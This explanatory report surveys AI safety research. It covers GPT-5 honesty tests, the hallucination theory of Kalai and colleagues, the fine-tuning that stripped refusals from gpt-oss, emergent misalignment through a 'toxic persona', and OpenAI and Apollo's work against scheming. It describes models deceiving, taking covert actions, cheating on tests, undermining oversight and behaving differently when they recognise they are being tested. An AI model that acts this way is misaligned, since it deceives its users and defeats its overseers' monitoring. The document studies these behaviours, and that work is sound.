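The first three tests closely resemble the training, which also used missing images, broken tools and impossible coding tasks. They show that the training worked in those situations, but not how far the honesty extends beyond them. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or poorly specified questions from outside researchers. GPT-5 recognized 53% of the cases where it should not answer, up from 44% for o3.

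For the last row, an automated monitor read the models' chains of thought and flagged deceptive responses. On a separate set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The 4.8% and 2.1% are therefore the rates of flagged responses, which include false alarms and some minor cases. The monitor could also miss deception that left no trace in the chain of thought.

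Some of OpenAI's charts for GPT-5 contained errors. In the launch video, a chart gave GPT-5's coding deception rate as 50%, which OpenAI later corrected to 16.5%, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that a chart of coding scores had bars of the same height for 69.1% and 30.8%. Altman blamed "human error" by tired staff and said the written post and system card were accurate, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*.

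In the corrected coding chart, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, just ahead of the 74.5% reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI used only the 477 problems it had validated on its own systems. Depending on how GPT-5 would have done on the other 23, its score on the full set could have been from about 71.5% to 76%, so the result does not establish a lead.

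### Why pretraining produces false statements

On September 5, 2025, OpenAI published an explanation of why models still hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced one cause to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and another to the tests that developers use afterwards.

Their argument about pretraining compares generating statements with a simpler task, classifying a given statement as valid or not. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect avoid every invalid one, so generation should be at least as hard as classification. They prove a precise version of this:

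generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible but false ones. Half of the classification test consists of valid statements, sampled by how often they occur in real text, and the other half consists of randomly chosen errors. The language model acts as the classifier, accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of real text the model accepts and the share of its own output it accepts.

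The proof follows from the two mistakes that a classifier can make:

- If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The more false statements it accepts, the more often the model generates one.
- If it rejects valid statements that make up a large share of real text, a well-calibrated model must also produce many statements that it would reject. Valid statements can account for only a small part of these, at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest are errors.

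Each kind of mistake carries half the weight in the classification test, which is where the factor of two comes from.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, and errors in real text would probably make the model's output worse. The bound is useful only when false statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, a model could improve its predictions by raising or lowering the probability of everything it accepts. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because its output looks nothing like real text.

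Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share to estimate that about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays are not in the training text. The model may remember the 200 birthdays perfectly, but it can only guess the ones it has never seen.

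This is the basis for the paper's rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least 20% wrong. The exact theorem is weaker because it subtracts δ and a margin for chance. Before subtracting δ, it guarantees a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

### Why tests reward guessing

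Post-training could teach a model to admit when it does not know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

They propose to subtract t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

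p − (1−p) × t/(1−t).

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3 and 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, used SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models to show that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure. The last row below applies a one-point penalty to these results.

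| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. If each wrong answer lost a full point, both models would score worse than a model that never answers. But neither model was told about a penalty before the test, and a model that was told might have answered fewer questions.

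### How far the explanation goes

Kalai and colleagues prove their argument about pretraining, but they offer only a survey of benchmarks to support their claim about the incentives that tests create. They did not run an experiment to see whether different scoring makes models hallucinate less. OpenAI's own results also count against their view that only a change to the main benchmarks can solve the problem. Under the usual scoring, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions. It lost two points of accuracy, which a developer can choose to accept.

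It is also difficult to define a false statement. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth by meaning. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but still assumes that everything in the training text is valid.

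The paper also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Cautious or partial answers do not fit neatly into the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also note that web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a model can still gain by guessing when its search fails.

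Some school exams and specialized hallucination tests already penalized wrong answers, but the benchmarks that developers compete on rarely did. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the 2025 survey gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with made-up facts.

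### Biological risk and the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, but considered it close to that level and wanted safeguards ready for later versions. The model scored higher than the typical expert on a virology test but lower on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

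The safeguards included automatically scanning conversations for dangerous biology and acting against users who break the rules. They work because GPT-5 runs on OpenAI's computers. The company gave up that control with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models released the same month. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, run them privately and train them further. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within a day, but it cannot recall copies of gpt-oss or see how people use them.

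Testing only the released model would miss the main risk, which is that someone trains it to stop refusing. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained almost all refusals out of gpt-oss-120b while keeping its general abilities intact. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, which they did not release.

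On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest, but it did about as well as o3 on four further tests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run. OpenAI had rated o3 below High, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

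Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and concluded that it might add a little biological capability but did not significantly advance what such models could do. They did not give the other models the same harmful training, which probably understated what those models could do and overstated gpt-oss's added risk, so this flaw does not undermine the conclusion. OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training data. This precaution seems to have achieved little, since the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

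Before the release, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine the method. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six of the 17 most urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth. For example, OpenAI had corrected a version of the laboratory protocol test that overstated the models' performance.

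In the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the study, but METR said its conclusions did not change.

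The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them with METR. The thresholds matter because o3, the study's main point of comparison, was itself close to High. By METR's account, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the protocol test. Outsiders can use the published scores to compare the modified gpt-oss with o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that both were below High.

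## Can narrow training make a model misaligned, and can training stop it from scheming?

OpenAI deliberately made a model dangerous to test the risks of gpt-oss, but Jan Betley and colleagues had found early in 2025 that a model can also become malicious by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

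How often it happens depends on the questions. The team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security course. The code was nearly the same in both cases, so the apparent intent behind it seemed to matter.

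### Which kinds of training cause it?

In June 2025 OpenAI showed that the effect extends well beyond code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

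Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

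Training on subtly wrong health advice produced misaligned answers about 60% of the time, compared with 17.7% for insecure code. Wang and colleagues attributed the gap to how they generated the data. Subtle errors also caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a concern because they are harder to find in a training set.

Safety training offered little protection in these experiments. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the standard version.

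Wang and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The model wrote its own answers instead of copying bad examples, and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. It became misaligned too, and this time the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, the researchers suggested that the model might already contain some representation of a misaligned character, which training only has to strengthen. The model's chain of thought supported this idea. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained model sometimes adopted another role, such as a "bad boy persona".

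Rewards can go wrong by accident, as they did when GPT-4o began flattering its users, so Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its misalignment score on their main test was 0%. In other tests, it confidently answered 27% of questions that required tools it did not have, compared with 17% for a similar model that did not cheat. It also undermined human oversight in 33% of the scenarios that offered a chance to do so, compared with 10% for the other model. This training was more realistic than deliberately rewarding bad advice, but its effect was narrower and the main test did not detect it.

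### Finding the "toxic persona"

As a language model processes text, it represents each piece internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that approximates the list as a sum of patterns:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each f is how active that feature is on the text. The autoencoder is trained to keep nearly all of the f values at zero, so only a few features account for any piece of text, and people can often work out what those features represent. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, using text from GPT-4o's pretraining because they expected the relevant features to have formed at that stage.

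Their search had three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on the 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They "steered" the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its pattern d to the activations. They turned features up in the original GPT-4o and down in the misaligned models, and limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
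3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment and read the passages on which each was most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up in the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 57%. Turning it down almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in the one trained on bad legal advice. Many of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

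They proposed that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, some of which are more likely than others to give bad advice. Under this explanation, strengthening those characters helps the model predict the bad advice in its new training data, but the model also acquires their other habits.

In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, OpenAI examined the features whose activity had fallen and reported that many were related to giving explanations and advice. The one that had fallen most was normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. Turning such features down in the original GPT-4o did much less to cause misalignment. Losing the helpful character therefore seems to remove a protection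 against misalignment, while the toxic persona actively causes it.

### What steering proves, and the rival explanations

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one feature and observed the result. It shows that the toxic persona feature can cause misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning works mainly through that feature. In OpenAI's test of factual accuracy, turning the feature up produced no wrong answers, while models trained on bad advice gave wrong answers 61 to 92% of the time. None of the ten features reproduced the full behavior of a fine-tuned model. OpenAI also called steering a "blunt instrument", since answers sometimes became incoherent at the strengths needed. The steering experiment also cannot confirm that the feature represents a "persona", which is the researchers' interpretation of the passages they read.

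Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) have since disputed this interpretation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, arguing that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training examples. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. They averaged prompts in groups and reported each model's best layer, which makes the link look stronger than it would be for single prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict how misaligned its answers will become.

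Two further results from Li and colleagues are hard to explain by a single, general "evil" character. Rewriting the training examples in another format while keeping their content reduced misalignment by about half on average. They also extracted the direction in the activations that marked misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

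Their most direct argument against personas is weaker. They instructed four unmodified models to act evil and found, on average, no link between harm and distance from the training data. But the models differed widely, and in one of them the link was as strong as after fine-tuning.

Nadaf, an independent researcher, found evidence for a persona that exists before fine-tuning. He compared a model's activations on identical text when it was told the speaker was reckless and when it was told the speaker was cautious. The differences overlapped across four unrelated fields. Blocking this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have prevented the fine-tuning's effect altogether, not just its spread. He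 tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

The two accounts may be compatible, since closeness to the training data could predict where a model misbehaves and a persona could describe how. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues considered the cause still contested in November 2026. The theories are hard to test against one another because each is based on different models, data and training methods. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in very different ways, which a theory that predicts only the score would not capture.

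### Early warning and repair

Developers could monitor the toxic persona feature during training for an early warning of misalignment, even without settling the cause. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions in the training data. Their test detected misalignment once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature became more active when only 5% was bad and the test score was still zero.

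This task was easier than the one a developer would face in practice, because the researchers already knew what misbehavior to look for, had questions that brought it out, and compared models before and after a short round of training. When they ranked features without using those questions, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100, but they did not establish whether someone without prior knowledge could have identified it as the cause.

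Training the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors did not fully return to their original level. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the wider misalignment without fully undoing the insecure-code training.

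Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on such repairs. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then passed the standard test almost perfectly, but in contexts that resembled the original bad data, it still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time, a low rate but about ten times that on the standard test. They found the same kind of hidden misalignment in models whose training data was only 5% insecure code. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become active at that same proportion, so its activation may have been a sign of a real problem that Wang and colleagues' test missed.

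*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and then to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They studied a single model from another company, so the result does not refute OpenAI's repair, but it is a reason to repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of equal length.

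### Teaching a model not to scheme

Nothing in these experiments suggests that the repaired models were concealing their misalignment. A scheming model, by contrast, would pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim, and it might behave well in a test because it knew it was being tested. On September 17, 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a study of scheming. OpenAI did most of the training, and Apollo led the testing, with limited access to the models' private chains of thought.

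Researchers cannot observe a secret aim directly, so they measured covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Covert actions are a reasonable stand-in for scheming because any scheme against a developer would need some concealment of this kind. But the measure also includes behavior that isn't scheming, such as when a model with no longer-term aim hides a failed task to get a better score. The study found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

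The obvious remedy is to penalize covert actions whenever a grader catches them. But that could teach a model either to stop scheming or to scheme more carefully, and both results would look the same in a test. OpenAI and Apollo tried to shape the model's reasons as well as its behavior, using a method called deliberative alignment. They trained o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of written principles and reason about them before acting. In abridged form, the main principles were:

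- Take no covert actions and do not deceive strategically, even under instructions or pressure to do so.
- Report violations, and when in doubt, assume that something is a violation.
- If there is no way to comply, refuse and tell a human.
- Share reasoning and intentions openly, and accept no excuse for breaking the rules, including a greater good.

Suppose a model has to deliver working software by a deadline and one check keeps failing. Training on outcomes alone might reward a report that leaves out the failure, if the grader does not notice. A model trained on the principles should treat the omission as a covert action and report the failed check. The aim is for the model to apply the same reasoning in situations the training did not cover.

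To test that, other researchers separately built 26 evaluations, with different methods and for different uses. The evaluations included more than 180 simulated environments. OpenAI also ran its own deception test on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use.

| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | About 30-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | About 30-fold |
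| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | About twofold |

The last row was measured with a different method, and OpenAI warned against comparing it directly with the others. It still matters most for ordinary users, and it shows deception in about one in seven of these conversations after the training. The improvement was much smaller in realistic conversations, as it had been for GPT-5, and OpenAI said it did not fully understand why.

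### Did the models recognize the tests?

One possible reason is that models often realize when they are being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the models' chains of thought, and less common when they added it. The models also recognized tests more often after the anti-scheming training. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and covert actions could be more common in real use than the measured 0.4% and 0.3%.

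OpenAI acknowledged this problem and pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning, unrelated to scheming, also makes models better at recognizing tests. This means the anti-scheming method is not the only cause, but it does not make the low rates more trustworthy. OpenAI also reported that the models quoted the principles and applied them in unfamiliar environments, and said that relying on the principles helped the training generalize.

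That evidence is also weak, because OpenAI argued that a chain of thought reveals a model's goals only if training has not put pressure on what the model writes there. Deliberative alignment trains the model to reason about particular principles, so we would expect its reasoning to mention them afterwards, whatever its motives. The drop in covert actions in unfamiliar environments is stronger evidence, although the model could have acted covertly less often partly because it recognized the tests.

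OpenAI also said that rare but serious failures remained after training, and that the approach depends on people being able to read and trust a model's reasoning. It urged developers to keep that reasoning readable until they have better methods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. It treated this as a future risk that would probably grow as models took on longer and more important tasks.

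Models' ability to recognize tests has since become a practical obstacle for evaluators. One outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two ways evaluators now try to measure the problem. They can count how often a model mentions being tested without being prompted, or ask it to tell test transcripts from records of real use. The second method can reveal an ability that a model has but does not mention.

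### The position in late 2026

Tests can still catch problems, because a model that fails one has shown a fault whether or not it recognized that it was being tested. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Journal said the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

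Withholding a finished model was a marked change for OpenAI, which had launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts. But a year after the anti-scheming study, OpenAI had still trained a model too deceptive to release. Meanwhile, written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what models are doing because they increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).
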